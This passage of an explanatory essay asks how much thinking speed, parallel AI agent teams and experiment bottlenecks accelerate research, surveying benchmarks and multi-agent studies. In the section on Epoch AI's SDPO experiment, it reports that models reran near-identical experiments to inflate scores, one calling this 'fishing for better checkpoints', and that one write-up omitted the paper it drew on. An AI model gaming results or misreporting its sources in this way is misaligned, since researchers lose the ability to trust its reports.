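Agents now seem to make use of long time budgets. On *InnovatorBench*, another set of AI research tasks, agents built on models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5 needed more than 11 hours to reach their best performance. They still had trouble with long-range decisions, and their faults included impatience, poor resource management and template-based reasoning. The 11 hours also include waiting for experiments to run, so they don't measure thinking time alone.

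Practice is another kind of extra time. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes a test in which models play the same board game ten times and can learn from each attempt. Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially. Earlier models learned much less from the same ten games. Running them a million times faster would have let them finish sooner, but they would not have learned more.

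### Work that is hard to check

In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Progress is hard to measure partly because it differs between kinds of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continue to improve exponentially at some work, but remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

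A faster agent can make more attempts in the same time, but it needs a way to check them to turn them into progress. An agent trying to make a program faster can time each version and keep the best, so every extra hour gives it another chance to improve. An agent looking for a promising research question has no comparable test. It can produce a thousand questions instead of ten, but the quality of the one it picks is still limited by its judgment.

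*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies that tested agents on this kind of open-ended research. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of a good but still unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both.

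More time would probably not have rescued these papers. According to R&D World, the agents struggled to decide which hypothesis deserved a week of computing and to recognize when an approach had failed. They also reviewed their own drafts, and across dozens of rounds of revision they never recommended acceptance. So the agents could tell that the work was not good enough, at least by the standard of their own reviews, but they did not work out how to fix it. Two papers are a small sample, though, and other agents might have revised better.

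### A large budget and no discovery

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, to test whether AI models given a lot of computing time could produce an invention. In a recent paper, human researchers had introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, equivalent to running one chip for over four months, and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results, and repeat this until they succeeded or gave up.

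Neither came close. Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying methods it already knew. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training time and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models used some of their budget to make useless methods look good. They repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model in training). This works because training results vary at random. If someone trains the same model 20 times and reports only the best run, that run will on average be nearly two standard deviations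 above the mean, even if the method does nothing. A researcher running a million times faster could produce far more false discoveries of this kind.

Newer models were available by the time Epoch AI finished. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of memorizing its details, so they did not have to invent the method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its write-up did not mention the paper. It still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text.

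Astra's better score therefore came mostly from knowing the answer, not from having extra time. A fast mind without the paper would have to discover that answer itself. The score also isn't good evidence that Astra is more inventive than Sol, because the test could no longer measure invention. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one. They also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

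The experiment covers only one invention, and 3,000 hours is little time compared with the centuries that a mind running a million times faster would have. With that much time, even a mediocre researcher might find SDPO or something better, but they would have to persist with the right idea once they had it. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results, although the method was known to work and the fault was almost certainly in its own attempt.

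## Can many minds working side by side replace one fast mind?

Hardware that could run one mind a million times faster could instead run a million copies of it at ordinary speed, if it had enough memory. Either way, it would produce about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. But the fast mind can do the copies' work as well as some work that they can't.

### Taking turns

The fast mind could imitate the copies by spending one subjective second on each copy's work in turn. It would complete a round of the whole group in one outside second, so anyone who wrote to a particular copy would get the same reply after the same wait. The copies could not imitate the fast mind on work in which each step depends on the one before, because all but one of them would be waiting.

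A fast mind would need a lot of memory to do the work of many copies by acting as each one in turn. After a few days, each copy would have its own recollections, and the fast mind would have to store them all and pick up each copy's work where it left off. With only one person's memory, it would soon forget which copy knew what, however fast it was.

### Amdahl's law

Most jobs mix steps that must wait for one another with steps that don't. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest speed-up that extra workers can provide:

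S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a job takes one person ten hours, and one of those hours is serial work that can't be split among workers. A million workers could do the other nine hours' work in 0.03 seconds, but the serial part would still take an hour, so they would finish only about ten times sooner than one person. One worker running a million times faster would finish the whole job in 0.036 seconds.

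| Serial share of the work | Speed-up from a million workers | Speed-up from one worker a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| A tenth | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| A hundredth | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| A millionth | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| None | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The law assumes that the job stays the same size, but a tax office with more clerks usually processes more returns. The extra returns add parallel work and barely change the serial part, such as agreeing on the rules. A large group can therefore produce a great deal even if it can't finish any one job much sooner.

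Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. With five agents, the law allows a speed-up of at most 3.6 times when 18 subtasks are independent, 1.7 when ten are, and 1.2 when only four are. The teams also sped up more when more subtasks were independent. They gained almost nothing on the most serial jobs, and their typical speed-up on the most parallel ones was only about 2.2 times. Amdahl's law doesn't count the time agents spend coordinating, so real teams will often speed up less than it allows.

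### Problems that resist splitting

Some jobs look serial only until someone finds a good way to divide them. One worker keeping a running total needs 999,999 additions in a row to add up a million numbers. With half a million workers, each could add one pair, a quarter of a million could then add pairs of those results, and the group would have the total after 20 rounds. Complexity theorists count a problem as efficiently parallel if the number of rounds grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and the number of workers grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself.

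The circuit value problem seems to have no such shortcut. The task is to find the output of a network of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, given the inputs. This is easy to do one gate at a time, but each gate may need the results of earlier ones. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The circuit value problem is "P-complete", which means that it is in P and that any other problem in P can be efficiently rewritten as a question about a circuit. A fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P.

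Most complexity theorists believe that some problems can't be solved much faster by working on many parts at once. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) adopt this belief as an assumption in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, and argue that progress on many AI tasks will require more steps in sequence, not just more computation side by side. One of their examples is predicting where colliding billiard balls will end up, since each collision changes the ones that follow. Another is a hard sudoku, in which most squares depend on others. A group could divide up many easy sudokus, even if they took the same total work as the hard one.

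A group can replace some serial steps with extra workers, but the number of workers needed grows very quickly. Suppose a detective has to make 1,000 yes-or-no deductions in a row, each depending on all the earlier answers. Assistants could start on the later deductions by preparing for every possible set of earlier answers. The first deduction has one version, the second has two and the third has four, so the first 19 have 524,287 versions in total and the first 20 have 1,048,575. A million assistants could therefore do 19 deductions in about the time of one and finish the case about 19 times sooner, while a detective running a million times faster would finish it a million times sooner.

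The theory applies to the hardest cases of a problem as the problem grows. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many particular cases may have parallel shortcuts, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. They include mathematical question answering among their serial problems, but the theory matters little for a school problem with six steps. Exhaustive search also has many independent steps. If each copy checked one route a minute, a million copies would take a month to check every round trip through 15 cities, the same time as the fast mind.

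### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

The same limit applies to language models. Most of them are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Liu and colleagues cite results by Merrill and Sabharwal showing that a transformer that has to answer immediately can do only a limited number of serial steps, however long the question is. If it writes out its reasoning first, each token adds more serial steps, so the model can in principle do inherently serial computations that it otherwise couldn't. A vote among a million transformers that all answer immediately would not remove the limit, because voting adds hardly any serial steps.

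In most experiments, reasoning for longer works better than combining many shorter attempts. In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck compared longer chains of reasoning with a majority vote among shorter ones. Voting helped, sometimes by more than ten percentage points, but it was almost always worse than longer reasoning that used the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a wider gap when a model had to carry out a long procedure without losing its place. Voting barely improved the model's reliability, while reasoning step by step improved it substantially. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues show that one long chain can match exponentially many short ones on some problems about whether two points in a network are connected.

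However, voting is a very limited form of cooperation. The voters can't divide the work or learn from one another, so these results are stronger evidence against repeated guessing than against teamwork.

### Can a fast mind do everything a group can?

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. A group needs a task that divides into parts, usually has to communicate more, and can't produce any single item as quickly. For example, someone thinking ten times faster might find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner, because they would mostly repeat one another's work.

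She also offers the counterexample that groups can do more productive thinking than one person, because their members often have different knowledge and approaches. She answers that a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times.

A fast mind can try different approaches one after another if it can learn them. At a million times human speed, it could complete a six-year medical degree in about three minutes, if books and teachers could supply the material that quickly. Switching talents or blind spots is harder, because thinking faster doesn't give an ordinary mind Einstein's abilities. Bostrom's MegaEarth, with its 700,000 Einsteins, therefore has talent that neither a fast ordinary mind nor a million copies of it would have.

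In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) compare a single pigeon with a flock, which has more senses, memories, processing and possible actions. Faster thinking replaces the extra processing, but it doesn't give a pigeon a second pair of eyes or let it fly in two directions at once. They argue that groups can sometimes solve problems in ways that individuals can't. For instance, a spread-out school of fish can compare conditions at many points at the same moment and infer which way they improve.

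Groups can also average out mistakes. If n people make independent errors, each with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, the variance of their average is σ<sup>2</sup>/n. Suppose people guessing the weight of an ox are typically wrong by 50 kilograms. The average of 10,000 independent guesses would typically be wrong by half a kilogram. One fast person guessing 10,000 times would repeat their own bias, and so would 10,000 copies of that person.

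These advantages come with drawbacks. Members have to share information and fit their results together, and some tasks can't be divided. A chimpanzee cracking a nut has to control both the nut and the stone precisely, so a second chimpanzee doesn't help. A million copies could form half a trillion pairs, far too many for every copy to talk to every other.

Readers of Grace's summary argued about whether science has already run into this problem. One estimated that important advances per scientist fell a thousandfold or more between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. He thought the decline happened because the scientific community can't absorb most of what its members produce. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. One described publishing a simple experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and then needing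 a much harder experiment for the next paper.

A fast mind would avoid much of the trouble of getting other people to read its work, although it would have to remember that work itself. But if the remaining discoveries are just harder, it would face the same difficulty as the group. The estimate doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Few people would expect science to keep its present pace with as few scientists as it had in 1800.

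### Teams of AI agents on equal budgets

A team of AI agents usually does more computation than a single agent built on the same model, so comparing the team with one quick attempt by the single agent is unfair. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Against these stronger baselines and others with matched computing budgets, teams were on average about four percentage points less accurate.

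In one of the nine studies, Choi and colleagues separated the effect of discussion from the effect of making several attempts. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and a simple vote on five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time. Debate among the five agents lowered this to 71.5%, which was still better than a single attempt.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi explains how this can happen. Let a be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent who is wrong, and b the chance that it misleads one who is right. Discussion then lowers average accuracy whenever it starts above

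p* = a / (a + b)

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 60% after one round, but a group that starts at 90% falls to 84%.

A version of Grace's argument also appears as a proof by Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Agents in a team compose their messages from the material they receive. One agent with all the material, C, could write the same messages, M, to itself and reach the same answer. Its lowest possible error rate therefore can't be higher:

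P<sub>e</sub>(C) ≤ P<sub>e</sub>(M)

The proof assumes that the single agent uses all its material perfectly, and it ignores how much computation that takes. In Tran and Kiela's experiments, on questions that require linking several facts, a single agent matched or beat every type of team when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The exception was a budget of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. They expect teams to become competitive when the material is so long or noisy that a single agent uses it badly.

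How much a team of agents helps depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from 2025 and equal limits on total turns. The table shows the change in performance compared with one agent, for the worst and best of four team structures.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
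|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Working in a computer terminal | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks, the average change was −0.3%. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news and a third looked at the company's operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the wall. A team had one member research the recipe and another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it used up its turns on messages.

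Teams also tended to lose their advantage on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The budgets were only roughly equal. Teams used between 58% and 515% more tokens, so extra computation may explain some of the gains in finance. But team members had to share a fixed number of turns, whereas a million copies would each have a full mind's time. The copies could still waste time on unnecessary meetings.

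*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of waste in a smaller experiment. A team with a planner, an executor and a critic completed 76.9% of simulated household tasks and a single agent completed 75.4%, which was not a significant difference. The team made 1.8 times as many model calls per task, but the planner and critic contributed almost nothing. All the agents ran on one small model, so a stronger model might make better use of the roles.

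Teams don't necessarily finish sooner either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs they could run but whose code they couldn't see. Teams built on GPT-5.6 Sol produced better programs than one Sol agent, but they cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. Extra agents helped most when they explored the original program before anyone wrote code. When several agents wrote the code, the leader had to fit more pieces together. This resembles Amdahl's law, since agents can easily divide the work of exploring a program but not the work of producing a coherent one.

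### Repeated attempts and shared discoveries

Many minds are most useful when attempts vary and someone can recognize the best one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of a large number N of independent attempts will on average score about

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

The formula gives about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean for 100 attempts and 5.3 for a million, so making ten thousand times as many attempts adds only a little over two standard deviations.

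Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* to explain why several small teams can do better than either agents working alone or one large team. They gave agents 12 long tasks with automatic scoring, such as speeding up code and formalizing proofs. The best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 agents working alone on ten of the 12 tasks. Sharing notes raised a typical team's score, and the researchers still had ten results to choose from. They also tried one team of 100 on four of the tasks, where it did worse than the ten small teams. Its members copied promising solutions from one another, which probably made them settle on one approach too early.

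Wang and colleagues also compared adding agents with adding time on one task. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents who shared notes for six hours used the same total agent time as one working for 12, but raised the average by 5.4 points. On this task, adding a second agent evidently helped much more than doubling the time.

A processor twice as fast could run the two agents in turns and get the same score in the same six hours, so the result doesn't show that a group beats a fast mind. It does suggest that a fast mind should sometimes act like a group by dropping its current idea and starting again. That may be hard for a human mind, which can't forget its first idea at will and so can't pursue a second as independently as a separate copy could.

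Sharing discoveries can help much more when progress is easy to check. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents play the games in ARC-AGI-3. Teams of five with a shared log solved 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. It took 33 separate agents to match the teams. In one game, teams of five succeeded 65% of the time, while no lone agent succeeded in 64 attempts. When one member passed a level, the others could see that the method worked and build on it.

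The advantage disappeared on a set of terminal tasks where the agents often couldn't tell which partial solution was better. Separate agents did better than coordinating ones when each had only a small budget, because coordination used up effort before it brought any benefit. Because every team member had its own allowance of moves, the main comparison doesn't show what one agent could have done with five times as many moves.

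### Is a successful group more intelligent?

If a hundred agents try a problem separately and one solves it, that agent may be no more able than the rest, only luckier. Something still has to recognize the right answer. In Wang and colleagues' experiments an automatic scorer did this, and they accept that picking the best team without one would be a separate problem. If a group depends on an outside checker, its success is partly due to that checker.

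Sharing notes makes the members of a group better informed, but not more intelligent. An agent that has read how a colleague passed a level can pass it too, and would probably play better alone than before. But it would not learn an unfamiliar game any faster.

The case for calling the group itself more intelligent is stronger. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, so if a group acts as one agent and can finish a game that its members can't finish alone, it scores higher than they do in that environment. At success rates above 1%, Park and colleagues' teams needed less than half as many tokens as separate agents to reach the same rate, so their advantage didn't come only from extra computation. Hutter allowed that a growing society might become more intelligent as a whole, and Genewein and colleagues include large collectives of agents among four possible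 routes to superintelligence.

Adding members can also make a group less intelligent than its best member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), Pappu, El and colleagues report that teams of language models performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member, even when the researchers told the teams who the expert was. The teams compromised between expert and inexpert opinions, and larger teams compromised more. A million copies of one mind would have no expert to overrule at first, but some might become experts as they studied different subjects.

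A group can become more productive without becoming more intelligent. A million clerks can check a million invoices in the time one clerk needs for one, but none of them checks any better. Park and colleagues' teams of five did more than increase output, because they usually solved a game that no lone agent had solved. Still, five Sonnet agents working together failed at 92% of the games, while Park and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the same benchmark.

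## How much does the outside world hold a fast thinker back?

Thinking faster doesn't speed up some of the events that a mind needs to observe. Cells take hours or days to grow and clinical trials take years, no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think. Hutter expected a mind that speeds up while the world around it doesn't to run short of new information. People who debate superintelligence and science disagree about how serious that shortage would be.

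### Thinkism

The writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a mind can solve any problem by thinking about it hard enough. In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website The Technium, he criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold. It emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced machines. Kelly says "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

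The people who proposed this scenario also wrote that humans could probably overcome the same difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. At a million times human speed, that would take only a few hours, so this is partly a claim about speed. Kelly replies that thinking would not be enough. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading everything written about them, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

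This objection is strong against instant breakthroughs but weaker against rapid progress. Kelly himself hopes that a superhuman AI would significantly speed up discovery, and nothing he says about experiments rules out a tenfold acceleration of science.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position between Kelly's and the one Kelly attacks. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he applies an idea from economics to intelligence. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, and a research project may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else it needs. He therefore wants to know the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much and how soon being smarter helps with a particular task.

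Amodei lists five things that can limit the returns to intelligence. Cells, animals and machinery respond at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, habits and governments change slowly. Nothing can get around physical laws such as the speed of light. Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because an intelligent system could invent a laboratory method that replaces slow experiments on animals, or help to build a bigger collider.

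He is optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that biologists sometimes lack ideas more than data. But they spent part of those years running experiments to learn what CRISPR does in bacteria, so better thinking would not have saved all 25.

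Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, runs at 10 to 100 times human speed and exists in millions of copies. So his forecasts don't show how much of the benefit would come from speed.

### A project with a hundred experiments

Suppose a project takes an ordinary mind 100 experiments, and each needs a week of thought and then a week of testing, or 200 weeks in all. The same mind running a million times faster would do all the thinking in about a minute but would still wait 100 weeks for the tests. A better mind at ordinary speed might choose its experiments so well that it needed only 20, and it would finish in 40 weeks.

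In general, a project with n experiments takes

T = n(w + t/s)

where w is the testing time for each experiment, t is the thinking time at ordinary speed and s is the speed-up. A faster mind reduces only the thinking time, while a better mind reduces n, which also saves testing time. However fast the mind is, the project can't take less than n × w, for the same reason that Amdahl's law limits what extra workers can do.

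The result changes if the experiments don't depend on one another and the laboratory has room for all of them.

| Case | Each experiment depends on the last | Experiments can overlap |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary mind | 200 weeks | 101 weeks |
| The same mind a million times faster | 100 weeks | 1 week |
| A million copies of it | 200 weeks, or less if they can divide the thinking | 2 weeks |
| A better mind at ordinary speed | 40 weeks | 21 weeks |

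The fast mind can also work on other projects while it waits. With enough laboratories, it could run about a million of these projects at once and finish them all in roughly 100 weeks. The better mind could manage only two at once, thinking about one while it tested the other. So the better mind would be the right choice for a single urgent cure, and the fast mind for a million less urgent ones.

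The benefit of speed also depends on how long tests take compared with thinking. A mathematician who never waits for a test could finish a million times faster. A programmer who runs a one-minute test after every hour of thought could finish at most 61 times faster. A company that spends a week planning each year-long drug trial would save only about 2% of its time.

These figures assume the fast mind gives the same answers sooner. It could instead think longer about each choice, since every week of testing gives it about 19,000 subjective years to think. To finish as soon as the better mind, it would have to cut its experiments from 100 to 40.

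### Ways around the wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests several ways abundant thinking could make up for slow experiments. Researchers could get more out of old data, replace some physical tests with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the most informative experiments. They could also run more experiments at once.

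Kelly anticipates the reply about simulation. He accepts that people will simulate cells and run the simulations faster than real cells, but says they must still check the results against cells that grow at the usual rate. That is true, but researchers don't have to check every result. Once they know a simulation is reliable, it can save them many experiments.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to match one year of its output. But laboratories first had to determine many structures by slow experiments so that AlphaFold could learn from them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that experiments still reveal details that AlphaFold misses, including some that matter for designing drugs.

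Running experiments in parallel helps only when they don't depend on one another's results. Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent in this way. But each discovery may still need a long series of experiments, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however many other trials run at the same time.

Digital work involves much shorter waits. If each software test took a second, the fast mind would still spend most of its subjective time waiting, but it could run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to plan a few. Kelly's objection is therefore much weaker for software and mathematics than for medicine.

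### Luuk's simulations

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how much intelligence can speed up research when the time for each test is fixed. The simulated agent has a pool of hypotheses and tests them one at a time. Some would increase its capabilities, but most lead nowhere. The agent can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others. The simulation measures how long the agent takes to make every gain it can.

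Luuk counts one system as more intelligent than another if it proposes more hypotheses that pass their tests, given the same knowledge and computing budget. In the simulation, intelligence is a single number, β. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is productive, the chance that its next choice is productive is

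β + (1 − β)r

The gain from greater intelligence is the ratio of these chances for two agents:

M = (β<sub>high</sub> + (1 − β<sub>high</sub>)r) / (β<sub>low</sub> + (1 − β<sub>low</sub>)r)

Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are productive, M is only about 1.7, because even a random choice often succeeds. If 5% are productive, M is about 6.2. As r, the share of productive hypotheses, approaches zero, M approaches 0.9/0.1, so the greatest possible gain is ninefold.

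The simulations stayed below that limit. The table shows the average time each agent took, in arbitrary units, where a digital test takes one unit and a physical test takes 100.

| Setting | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, with most of the knowledge already available | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays for authorization | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
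| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays for authorization | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Superintelligence helped about as much in the physical setting as in the digital one, but the superintelligent agent still took 93 times as long in the physical setting. Luuk concludes that a large advantage over ordinary researchers need not mean rapid progress. Waiting for authorization reduced the advantage, because the superintelligent agent wasted little time on bad hypotheses and so spent a larger share of its time waiting.

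Thinking takes no time in this model, so every agent in effect thinks infinitely fast. The simulations compare minds of different quality and don't test the effect of speed. To include speed, suppose each physical test also required 100 units of thinking time at ordinary speed. An ordinary mind would then take about 17,500 units, the same mind running a million times faster about 8,750, and the better mind at ordinary speed about 1,960. Choosing tests well would save more time than thinking faster, as in the project with 100 experiments.

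How much more depends on numbers Luuk chose. If ordinary researchers picked the best hypothesis only once in a thousand tries, instead of once in ten, the limit would be 900 instead of nine. The simulations work out the effects of an assumed difference in intelligence, so they can't show how large the difference between people and a superintelligence would be.

Luuk calls the fixed testing time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that researchers would also have to spend time testing any new experimental method. But he accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out.

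The model also lets an agent test only one hypothesis at a time, with a yes-or-no result. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples contains a virus. Testing them separately takes about 500 tests on average. But a researcher who tests a mixture of half the samples can rule out 500 at once, and can find the infected sample in ten tests by repeating this on the samples that remain. This researcher is no better at guessing which sample is infected, so β would not reflect the improvement. A fast mind could easily think of a method like this during a week's wait, even if its first guesses did not improve.

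### Choosing experiments well

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with human experts. It used eight AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI model wrote the code and ran the experiments one at a time on a single H100 chip. Each attempt was allowed 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each.

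If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The same 2.3-fold advantage would cut testing in the 100-experiment project from 100 weeks to about 43.

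Thinking did not use up chip time, so thinking faster did not directly make a model more efficient. Efficiency depended mainly on which experiments the model chose and what it learned from them, so TasteVal tests the quality of a model's thinking more than its speed. But a fast model could fit more thinking into the 120 hours, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether that would help.

They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to decide in advance what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose 1.38 times, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference. A 1.38-fold improvement would reduce 100 weeks of testing to 72, still far from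 the 40 that the fast mind would need to match the better one. However, 200,000 tokens is very little compared with 19,000 years of thought.

A researcher who can predict a result accurately doesn't need to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn described 1,173 completed experiments to models and asked them to predict the scores, with earlier results from the same project as a guide. The best models closed half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. This is good evidence that thinking can replace some testing, at least in AI research.

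Other parts of the study favored people. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few problems. They also found no genuinely new invention among 540 of the models' final submissions. Results on all eight problems were quick to check, so the study provides little evidence about fields where a single test takes months.

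### A century in a decade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches human effort, which makes it ten million times larger within a decade. They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require only a 600-fold increase, allowing for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. The models of explosive growth that Ord discusses include the same two effects.

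Waiting for experiments weakens the argument. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider what would happen if the rate of progress rose only with the logarithm of research effort, because extra researchers would eventually have little to do except wait. Technology now improves by about 1.5% a year on their measure, and each tenfold increase in effort would add about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold increase would bring the rate to 19.6%, above the 15% needed for a century of progress in a decade, but this calculation doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear" under these assumptions.

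They also point out that progress doesn't have to be equally fast everywhere. Even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields with few slow experiments could add up to a century's worth. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure total progress, but it wouldn't help someone waiting for a cancer treatment if medicine hadn't advanced.

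In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. If AI discovers drugs faster, for example, clinical trials may still take years because of regulations and safety risks. For them, the next step is to ask whether computer models could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. In a talk earlier that year, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allowed that this general approach might fail after a sudden break, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

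Kapoor and colleagues complain that people who predict a century of progress in a few years often ignore such obstacles, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example of the prediction. The complaint is unfair to Amodei, who includes human constraints among his five limits. It would also be unfair to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who note that a US government meeting to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine was held almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give at least 15 days' notice. A mind running a million times faster than ours would experience those 15 days as about 41,000 years.

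The two sides also measure different things, since MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly count discoveries and inventions, while Kapoor and colleagues look at how people's lives change. AI could invent a century's worth of medical technology in a decade while hospitals adopt only a small part of it. Kapoor and colleagues' view is more convincing for technologies that need trials, permits or public trust than for mathematics, where other mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it.

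### Does waiting make a mind less intelligent?

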